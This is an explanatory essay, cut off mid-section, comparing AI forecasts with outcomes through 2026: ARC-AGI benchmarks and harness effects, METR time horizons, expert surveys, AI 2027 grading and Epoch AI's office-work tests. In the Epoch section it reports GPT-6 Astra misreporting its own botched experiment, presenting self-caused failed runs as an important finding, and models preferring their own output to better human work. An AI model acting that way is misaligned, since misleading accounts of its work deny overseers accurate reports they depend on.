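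Many researchers share these doubts. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a panel's report on the future of AI research, which included a survey with 475 respondents. On the question about AGI, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it.

Some of these claims are specific enough to grade by the rules used for the optimists.

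| Claim | Due | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marcus (March 2022): deep learning is hitting a wall | 2022 | Wrong |
| Marcus (2022): AI will manage fewer than three of five named tasks | 2029 | Not yet due |
| LeCun (2022): no text model will ever learn that the object moves with the table | None | Refuted by 2023 |
| LeCun (January 2025): within five years, nobody sensible will use language models as the main part of an AI system | 2030 | Not yet due |
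| AAAI respondents (2025): scaling current approaches is unlikely to produce AGI | None | Cannot be graded |

Marcus's sentence about scaling limits is hedged with "may", like Minsky's 1961 forecast, so neither can be refuted. His title had no such hedge, and new results soon counted against it. Minerva reached 50% on the MATH benchmark three months later, and in 2023 GPT-4 scored 86% on MMLU, up from GPT-3's 44%. The title would have been easier to defend in late 2024. That November, Ilya Sutskever, who had helped start the deep learning boom and had since left OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, had levelled off.

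The five tasks come from a $100,000 bet that Marcus offered Elon Musk. The tasks are following a film, reliably answering questions about a novel, cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and converting arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. AI already converts many difficult proofs, but the task requires it to convert any proof it is given.

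### What changed in 2024

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a *reasoning model*, which is a language model that writes out a long working before it answers. On that year's AIME, a contest for strong American school pupils, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training, solved 12%. OpenAI said little about how it had trained o1, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek explained its own procedure:

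1. Give the model a problem with a known answer and let it make 16 attempts.
2. Have a simple program give each attempt a reward *r*, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Compare each attempt with the others by calculating (*r* − mean) / standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.
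4. Adjust the network's parameters to make the attempts with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely.

In this training, nobody shows the model how to solve the problem or grades its intermediate steps. Yet DeepSeek's experimental model R1-Zero began to write longer solutions and to recheck its earlier steps, and LeCun's formula does not allow for such rechecking. The model's AIME score rose from 16% to 71%.

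The procedure works only if the model can already solve some problems occasionally, because it learns nothing from a problem when all 16 attempts are wrong. It also requires checking the answers automatically, which is easy for a sum but hard for Simon's sick-leave policy.

Developers can improve accuracy further by using more computation for each answer. The model can write out more steps before answering, or it can attempt the same problem many times and give its most common answer. If 40% of the attempts are right and the wrong ones are scattered over many values, the most common answer will nearly always be right. Using the most common answer from 64 attempts raised o1's score from 74% to 83%.

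Researchers disagree about whether this was scaling or a new method. The case for scaling is that DeepSeek did not change the design of its network, reinforcement learning was decades old, and results still improved with more computing power. But ARC Prize (2025) called reasoning systems a new technology "on par with the invention of LLMs" (large language models). The foundation's paper on its latest test, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), adds that in March 2026 even the newest language models did poorly on its simplest puzzles if they had to answer without reasoning first, so more text and larger networks had not been enough.

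The new training started from a finished text predictor and added a different source of learning. It was therefore more than scaling, but not a paradigm shift in the sense of one method replacing another. This distinction affects how to interpret the AAAI result, because the survey's phrase "current AI approaches" covers both text predictors and reasoning models, and the reasoning model o1 had been out for only six months when AAAI published the results. There is good evidence that larger text predictors alone would not produce AGI, but respondents who also meant reasoning models made a much bolder claim, which nobody can judge yet.

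### Chollet's puzzles

If intelligence is efficiency in acquiring skills, as Chollet defined it in 2019, a test of it must use tasks that the person or machine has not practised. The test he published with that definition, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of small coloured grids. Each puzzle gives a few examples of an input grid and the output it should become. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. A simplified version of one puzzle might have these two examples, where G is green, Y is yellow and a dot is black:

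```
. G G G .        . G G G .
. G . G .   ->   . G Y G .
. G G G .        . G G G .
```

. G G G .        . G G G .
. G . . .   ->   . G . . .
. G G G .        . G G G .
```

The first example fits the rule "paint the middle of each shape yellow", but the second doesn't, because its open shape stays unchanged. The simplest remaining rule is to paint any area completely surrounded by green. Most people see this at once, and knowledge of history or chemistry wouldn't help.

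ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format as the first version but needs several steps of reasoning. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle, up from 30.

| Date | Version | System | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 1 | Competition winner, searching through combinations of hand-written operations | About 20% |
| 2024 | 1 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| 2024 | 1 | Competition winner, a network that trained further during the test | 53.5% |
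| December 2024 | 1 | OpenAI's reasoning model o3 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times the computation |
| 2025 | 2 | Competition winner, a small language model | 24% |
| December 2026 | 2 | Competition winner | 91.25% |

The systems did not all attempt the same hidden puzzles, so small differences in score mean little, but the jump from GPT-4o to o3 is far too large to be due to different puzzles. Two techniques helped the competition entries. In *test-time training*, a system adjusts its network on the examples in the puzzle it is about to solve. In a *refinement loop*, it proposes a solution, tests it and revises it. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) calls the refinement loop the defining theme of the 2025 contest. Both techniques let a system learn about the particular puzzle, which a plain text predictor with fixed parameters does only in a limited way.

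High scores on the first two versions may overstate how well these systems handle unfamiliar problems, because developers can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that led to correct ones. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports a sign that something like this had happened. Google's Gemini 3 received a puzzle as a grid of numbers, with no mention of ARC or colours, and wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, as they are in ARC. This shows that Gemini had seen such puzzles in training, but not how much that contributed to its score.

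### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has at most seven kinds of action, but is not told the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and each level builds on what the player learned in earlier ones.

The score rewards players for needing few actions. For each level, the testers ranked the people who had finished it by their number of actions and took one near the middle as the human baseline, *h*. A system that finishes the level in *a* actions scores

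(*h* / *a*)²,

up to a limit slightly above 100%. If the baseline is 10 actions and the system takes 20, it scores 25%. If it takes 100, it scores 1%. Thinking between moves costs nothing.

Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. If a system matches the baseline on levels 1 and 2, takes twice as many actions on level 3, and never finishes level 4, it scores (1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25) / 15, or 25%, for the game. A system can therefore make a fair amount of slow progress and still score low.

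The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is about people collectively. Ten members of the public tried each game, and it qualified if at least two of them finished it, so no one person had to be able to finish them all. The baseline also leaves out everyone who gave up on a level, so it is higher than the average participant's performance.

The best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.51% in March to 7.78% in July, achieved by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI was puzzled that a model that had solved open problems in mathematics did so badly at the benchmark's games. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it blamed the official harness, which did not keep the model's reasoning from one move to the next.

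### Two scores for one model

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. In the *standard harness*, a model keeps only the notes it writes and loses the rest of its reasoning after every move. The *provider adapter* keeps that reasoning and compresses it when it gets too long.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 7.8% | |
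| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December 2026) | 81.2% | |

The December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning setting at "none". That is 34 points more than it scored with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. Astra's best run with the adapter also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098 for the best standard run, because the model kept its earlier work and did not have to redo it.

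Many people compared GPT-6.2 Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but those scores come from different harnesses. In the standard harness Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement on Sol's 7.8% in two months. The choice of harness can also change the ranking. Astra is well behind Claude Fable 5.2 in the standard harness, but someone who saw only its 99.9% in the adapter would probably assume it was ahead.

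A harness is harder to accept when its designers build in knowledge of the games. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University built one while looking at three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game it had not been built for, and left it at 0% on another. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper cites this result as a reason to keep such harnesses off the official leaderboard, since their scores partly reflect the designers' intelligence.

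Schema, the harness that Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Schema*, is somewhere in between. It contains no rules for particular games, but it makes the model work like a scientist:

1. The model writes a program that predicts what each action will do.
2. The harness runs the program on every move so far and reports any wrong predictions, which the model then corrects.
3. The harness searches inside the program for a sequence of actions that should reach the goal.
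4. It carries out the sequence one action at a time and stops as soon as the game does something the program did not predict.

On the 25 public games, models that had scored between 1% and 20% without tools scored between 86% and 99% with Schema. On the ten hardest games, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 73% with the full harness, 59% when it had to describe the game in prose instead of a program, and 52% without stopping at the first surprise. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the models could already understand unfamiliar environments and lacked only the right harness. The public games are weak evidence for this, because they are easier than the private ones and anyone designing a harness can study them. But on another set of games with hidden rules, Schema also raised GPT-6 Astra's wins from 11 to 19 out of 21 at a medium reasoning setting.

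The standard harness is better for comparing models, because it tests them all in the same way. The adapter's score counts when measuring the gap with human intelligence, which depends on the best that AI systems can do under stated conditions. Memory of one's own reasoning is useful for nearly any task, and the people in the tests had it too.

### The December 2026 prizes

The annual competition has stricter conditions. Entries run on limited hardware without internet access and are tested on games and puzzles that only a very small group has seen. Winners must publish their code. According to Faisal, Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25%, up from 24% a year earlier, and four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. The $700,000 grand prize for that version remains unclaimed.

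*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading entries. It used an open language model, which was compressed for the games to fit on a single graphics processor. The system tested guesses about the rules by trying short batches of actions, and saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, and Frieder found no single component that accounted for the result. When the test launched, the best models scored about 0.5%. Within nine months, people outside the largest companies had published systems that scored above 70%.

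This progress is also evidence against the claim in the April 2026 *ARC-AGI-3* paper that reasoning models remained limited to subjects in which they had enough knowledge and exact feedback during training. The games were designed to require almost no knowledge, yet Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The claim could still be true if OpenAI trained Astra on many similar games, but outsiders cannot check this because the company does not publish its training data.

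### Why a full score is not proof of AGI

The foundation counts a system as AGI only if it can learn everything that people can learn, just as efficiently. ARC-AGI-3 tests this on small turn-based games. A system that fails at them is not AGI by this definition, but success would not show how well it learns to calm an angry customer or repair a boiler. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, expects "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks".

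The score also measures only one kind of efficiency. It does not count the computation a system uses or what it learned beforehand, both of which are central to Chollet's definition. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the human testers earned at most about $20 a game, so Astra would not yet meet the cost condition for HLMI on this task.

Marcus also sees the result as a vindication. He had argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world, and ARC Prize found that Astra wrote down the rules of each game in a compact symbolic shorthand and used it to plan. He was right that such models are useful. But he had expected them to come from a hybrid design, whereas Astra, as far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, is a trained network that writes the symbols itself. The result counts against LeCun's view too, since a system that started as a text predictor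 built working models of unfamiliar environments. However, a grid that changes only when the player moves is much simpler than a kitchen, so the result doesn't settle his point about the physical world.

In December 2024, when o3 did well on the first version of ARC-AGI, Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when it is impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that standard, replacing each version once AI masters it is fair as long as ordinary people find the new one easy. ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, is meant to test whether AI can invent new ideas instead of applying known ones. Most people rarely invent new ideas, so the designers will have to show that untrained testers can pass.

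## Forecasts for 2025 and 2026 compared with what happened

Since 2024, many people have predicted what AI would do within a year or two, often as a score on a named benchmark. Nobody can yet score a forecast of human-level AI for 2040, but the forecasts for 2025 have all come due, and events have already settled many of those for 2026.

### What 421 people expected of 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the year ahead, and 421 people answered. Epoch AI later compared their answers with the results. Most respondents were fairly new to the field. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, far earlier than the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys did. Five questions were about benchmarks.

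| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems (a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: tasks from computer security competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a desktop computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
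| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecasts were almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, 13 points too low on OSWorld and 20 points too low on Cybench. Some respondents guessed too low on Cybench because they didn't extend the trend in earlier scores. Others thought companies would avoid publishing strong hacking results because these might attract scrutiny.

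The FrontierMath forecast matched the result partly by luck. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, which scored about 24%, while people were still submitting forecasts. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it.

Some respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Across the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of these ranges contained the result. This is very good calibration, but five related questions are too few to prove much skill.

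The respondents did less well on OpenAI's risk ratings for its own models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, and their average of 0.26 is slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

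People who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as people who expected it later, so the accuracy of someone's short-term score forecasts is little help in judging their HLMI forecast. Some people who expect HLMI later agree that scores will rise quickly but doubt that high scores mean much for real work.

### How METR measures the length of a task

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tracks progress by the length of the software and research tasks that models can complete. Length means the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model takes. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length at which it should succeed half the time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the calculation:

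1. Skilled people do the tasks, and METR records how long they take.
2. The model attempts each task about eight times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success, *p*, to the human time, *t*.

The curve can be written as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵏ),

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Take *h* = 8 hours and *k* = 1. The model then completes 50% of eight-hour tasks, 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is only two hours, so a forecast has to say which success rate it means.

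*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) put o3's 50% horizon at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, or grown a little over threefold a year. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* reported much faster growth in early 2026 and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. No slowdown had appeared by November, when horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, still about tenfold growth a year, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). By then, GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

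Long time horizons are hard to measure. METR had only 19 tasks longer than eight hours when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has since added much longer tasks, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were about equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore took much less improvement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

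### Forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers hard programming problems, and a later round covers METR's horizon. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, also checked forecasts they had published themselves.

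| Made | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2024 | AI researchers | AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054 | September 2026 |
| 2025 | Todd | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Late 2025 | LEAP experts | 14% on hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% within weeks |
| January 2026 | Cotra | 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026 | About a working week by November |
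| April to May 2026 | LEAP experts | 80% horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours on 8 May |
| April to May 2026 | LEAP superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours on 8 May |
| April to May 2026 | LEAP public | 3 hours | 3.1 hours on 8 May |

The best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the LEAP survey opened on 20 April, so it nearly exceeded the forecasts before the survey closed. Todd's forecast of 6 hours was more accurate. If the curve were as steep as in the example above, a 50% horizon of 40 hours would mean an 80% horizon of 10 hours, well above Todd's figure too.

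The 33% programming score came from solving 5 of 15 problems, so it is less impressive than it looks. But Todd reports that the best score had reached 53% by the end of 2025, so the experts' forecasts were still far too low.

Cotra had allowed for faster growth than the long-run trend, and gave a 60% probability that the result would fall between 15 and 40 hours. By March she thought her median was much too low and guessed over 100 hours by the end of the year. METR's November figure is well below that, although newer models have come out since GPT-6 Astra.

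*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's 50% horizon at around 15 to 40 minutes when it must answer without first writing out its reasoning. The paper reports that the researchers had expected models to reach 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by 2030 under the same condition.

Very fast progress did not always come when people thought it might. Ryan Greenblatt had seen good arguments that the 50% horizon could reach eight hours by August 2025, but it didn't (*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, 2025). People who extend trend lines had long expected AI to beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027 (Alexander, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, 2026), and they were about right. By November 2026, AI systems equalled or beat those forecasters on ordinary forecasting questions (Alexander, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, 2026).

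### Mathematics

Todd's forecast of 32% on FrontierMath was higher than most of the LEAP panel's, and he did not expect 97% until 2030. The AI Digest's respondents had been much bolder, forecasting 40% a year earlier. Todd gives two reasons for his mistake. He set many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step, when doubling a low score may take as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%.

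The researchers' forecast was worse. More than 1,000 people who had published at leading conferences took part in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey. Their median date for AI to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematics problems with a $1 million prize each, was 2054. OpenAI published a solution to one of them on 8 September 2026, 28 years before that date.

The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians did not know whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. The computer-checked proof shows that it does not always do so, because a smooth outside force can drive the speed to infinity at some point. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

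The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that infinite speeds can arise with no outside force, as Terence Tao describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026). The dispute leaves unclear how much of the idea came from a machine, but the 2054 forecast was wrong either way, because AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October.

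Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027, which gives a Brier score of 0.86. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that AI would soon produce world-class mathematicians. Gary Marcus called this "pure fantasy", but Schmidt was right. Some other predictions in this area were too early. Jessica Taylor, who writes as jessicata, collects and grades public predictions each year. One of them gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. That did not happen, so the score is 0.36.

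### AI 2027 and its pace multiplier

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of the next few years with numerical forecasts. In it, AI takes over all programming at the leading company by early 2027 and develops into superintelligence, far beyond any person, during that year.

Two of its authors have checked the scenario against events. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, use a pace multiplier, where 1 means that events are keeping up with the scenario and 0.5 means that they are moving half as fast. For something that has already happened, this amounts to

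multiplier = time predicted / time taken.

For example, the scenario predicted that an AI company would reach a value of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached it in October, after six months, which gives a multiplier of 2/6, or about 0.33. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025 was 74.5%, well below the predicted 85%.

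In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated the overall pace at about 65%, after first combining the predictions within each category. A plain average of the individual predictions would have given 75%, but they consider that a worse guide. By July, more data had raised their estimate to about 75%.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, developments it placed at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, would take about 32 months and arrive at the end of 2027. Those it placed at the end of 2027 would arrive in mid-2029. At 75%, the two dates would be August 2027 and the end of 2028. These estimates assume a constant pace, but Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, which would delay the dates by up to a year.

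Their personal forecasts have changed considerably. Between the start of 2026 and April, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that AI would surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

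The reason was a new estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR judged that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI probably caused about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this is five months ahead of the scenario. But METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic also removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can hardly check the estimate that moved the whole team's forecast.

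### What company leaders predicted

Todd thinks the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. His rule is that when they said "six months", people should have expected six to eighteen months.

| Made | Forecaster | Forecast | Due | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | Elon Musk | AI is "probably" smarter than any single person | 2025 | Did not happen |
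| January 2025 | Sam Altman of OpenAI | The first AI agents may join the workforce | 2025 | Partly true of programming |
| March 2025 | Dario Amodei of Anthropic | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed the deadline |
| 2025 | OpenAI | An automated "research intern" | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measure |
| 2025 | OpenAI | AI makes "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028 | 2026 and 2028 | Significant ones came in 2026 |
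| September 2025 | Musk | AI might be smarter than any single person at anything | 2026 | Has not happened |

Amodei's forecast, which Fore (2025) reported in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, was for the next three to six months. Taylor marked it false, taking it to mean useful code and not just the number of lines. In early 2026, according to Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI*, Amodei said that some Anthropic engineers no longer wrote any code themselves. That fits Todd's rule at one AI company but is weak evidence about programming elsewhere. Amodei added that AI might do most or all software engineering from start to finish within six to twelve months, a period that has not quite ended.

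Altman hedged his forecast that AI agents would join the workforce, and whether it came true depends on what "join" means. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks it as missed. That seems strict, because Anthropic's programming agent was earning more than $500 million a year by September 2025, though agents had little effect on most jobs outside programming.

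Musk's second forecast, which Axios reported in *Shield your eyes* (2025), has a few weeks left to come true, but it is safe to call it wrong. In the test Hong describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), no model met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees on any task.

These cases give Todd's rule limited support. Tripling a deadline makes it easier to meet, and several of the tripled deadlines are still years away. OpenAI's forecast about discoveries was too cautious, which the rule doesn't allow for. The rule also fails for Musk's 2019 promise of a million robotaxis the following year. It seems to work best for software, where companies can see their own unreleased models before they make predictions.

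### Revenue and jobs

Forecasters underestimated revenue more than almost anything else. The AI Digest's respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. Many had assumed that revenue would double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two had passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027* predicted that the largest company would be earning only $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion.

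Most forecasters expected little effect on employment or economic output by 2026, and Todd finds they were right. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (Hamel and Zanini, 2026) cites a research review that concluded most data show little sign of job losses or lower wages across the economy. Peter Cappelli of the Wharton business school, writing in Fortune (2026), says AI is expensive to introduce and spreads through workplaces more slowly than people think.

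AI use at work grew slightly faster than expected. Most of the forecasters Todd compares expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%. That is still a small share, which helps explain how revenue could rise sharply while employment hardly changed.

The boldest forecast about jobs is still open. In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. The median LEAP expert expected a much milder effect at the largest technology companies, with people who have no more than a year's experience making up about 7% of new hires until 2040. Their share had already fallen from 15% in 2023 to 7% in late 2025.

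### Who chooses the forecasts and the tests

Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated AI, while Taylor finds that most of the predictions about 2025 she graded were too optimistic. They looked at different people. Taylor collects striking public statements, which she notes are more likely to come from people who expect dramatic progress. LEAP asks everyone on its panel the same questions, so its results are better evidence of what informed people expected.

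Todd also grades his own forecasts. This matters little for FrontierMath, where anyone can compare 32% with 94%, but he chose which forecasts to discuss and which of his informal remarks to count as "on track". His verdict on company leaders is more open to doubt because it depends on how he interprets their loosely worded claims. Self-grading does not always produce a flattering result. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018 and counts 33 as fully correct.

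A more serious objection is that people build benchmarks for tasks that AI is about to master. Developers have little use for a test on which every model scores zero for years. Most popular tests also have answers that a computer can check, which makes it easy to train models on those tasks. AI can therefore beat forecasts about benchmarks without getting closer to doing most jobs.

METR's November update supports this objection. When models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) also admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows at which time horizon, if any, AI could replace a company's programmers.

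Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's trend with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. By extending METR's results, he estimates that the best models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure for real research work, which is about 12 minutes. The ratio is 33 when he compares the same models. Yet OpenAI said that same September, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), that its agents could carry out well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days.

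Both can be true, because an agent that sometimes completes a task of several days may still fail at many short ones. Real requests are also often vague, and some are impossible. If one request in ten is impossible, a model must complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and if more than one in five is impossible, no model could reach 80% on tasks of any length. Naam's 12 minutes therefore probably understates what the models can do, but it is still a good reason to check their work after giving them a day-long task.

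## What AI still does worse than people in late 2026

Most benchmarks use tasks whose answers a computer can check. Office work also requires judging whether a chart is clear or an experiment was worth running. In 2026 Epoch AI began to test models on its own employees' work, which involves a good deal of such judgement.

### Office work at Epoch AI

The tests grew out of a trial in February, when Anson Ho of Epoch AI gave the best available agents some of his own tasks. The agents failed every one, though Ho expected that to change by the end of the decade. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the larger version, called the Automation Reports, in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models received 11 tasks in five areas: designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools, investigating AI data centres and planning research. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account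 and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

People graded the results against the requirements Epoch has for its employees' work. A model's score is the share of requirements it met, and Epoch could hand a task over only to a model that scored 100%. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place with an average of 65%, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). Hong tested six models again in November. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, but none of the six scored 100% on any task.

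Those two models led Epoch's index of many benchmarks, on which Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). They are nearly level on the index but 17 points apart on Epoch's own work, so the benchmarks evidently don't measure something that matters in an office.

A model can meet 82% of requirements on average and still pass no tasks, because passing a task means meeting all of its requirements. If a task has ten requirements and a model has an 82% chance of meeting each one, its chance of meeting all ten is 0.82¹⁰, or about 14%. At 65% per requirement the chance is about 1%, and at 95% it is 60%. A fairly modest rise in a model's average could therefore take it from passing almost no tasks to passing most of them. This calculation assumes that all requirements are equally hard, but the ones models still miss are probably the hardest.

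The models did best at programming and data analysis and worst at tasks that depend on judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphics to work from but crammed too much into a chart, while a human designer given the same task produced a simple one. In November the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the main finding in their results. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

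Epoch is a small research organisation, and its staff were judging whether a machine could do their own jobs. New employees' first drafts often need revision too, but the models had no chance to revise theirs. The choice of tasks also makes the gap look somewhat larger than it is. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and the staff now partly automate that step. In November, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would, though not as well as an employee.

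### Choosing experiments and inventing methods

Two tests of research ability published in October 2026 seem to contradict each other. In one, an AI model chose experiments more efficiently than human experts. In the other, two models failed to come close to a single idea from a recent paper.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, separated the choice of experiments from the programming:

1. The model under test receives a problem in AI research, such as selecting data to train a language model on, and describes an experiment in words.
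2. A second model, the same one for every participant, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the score.
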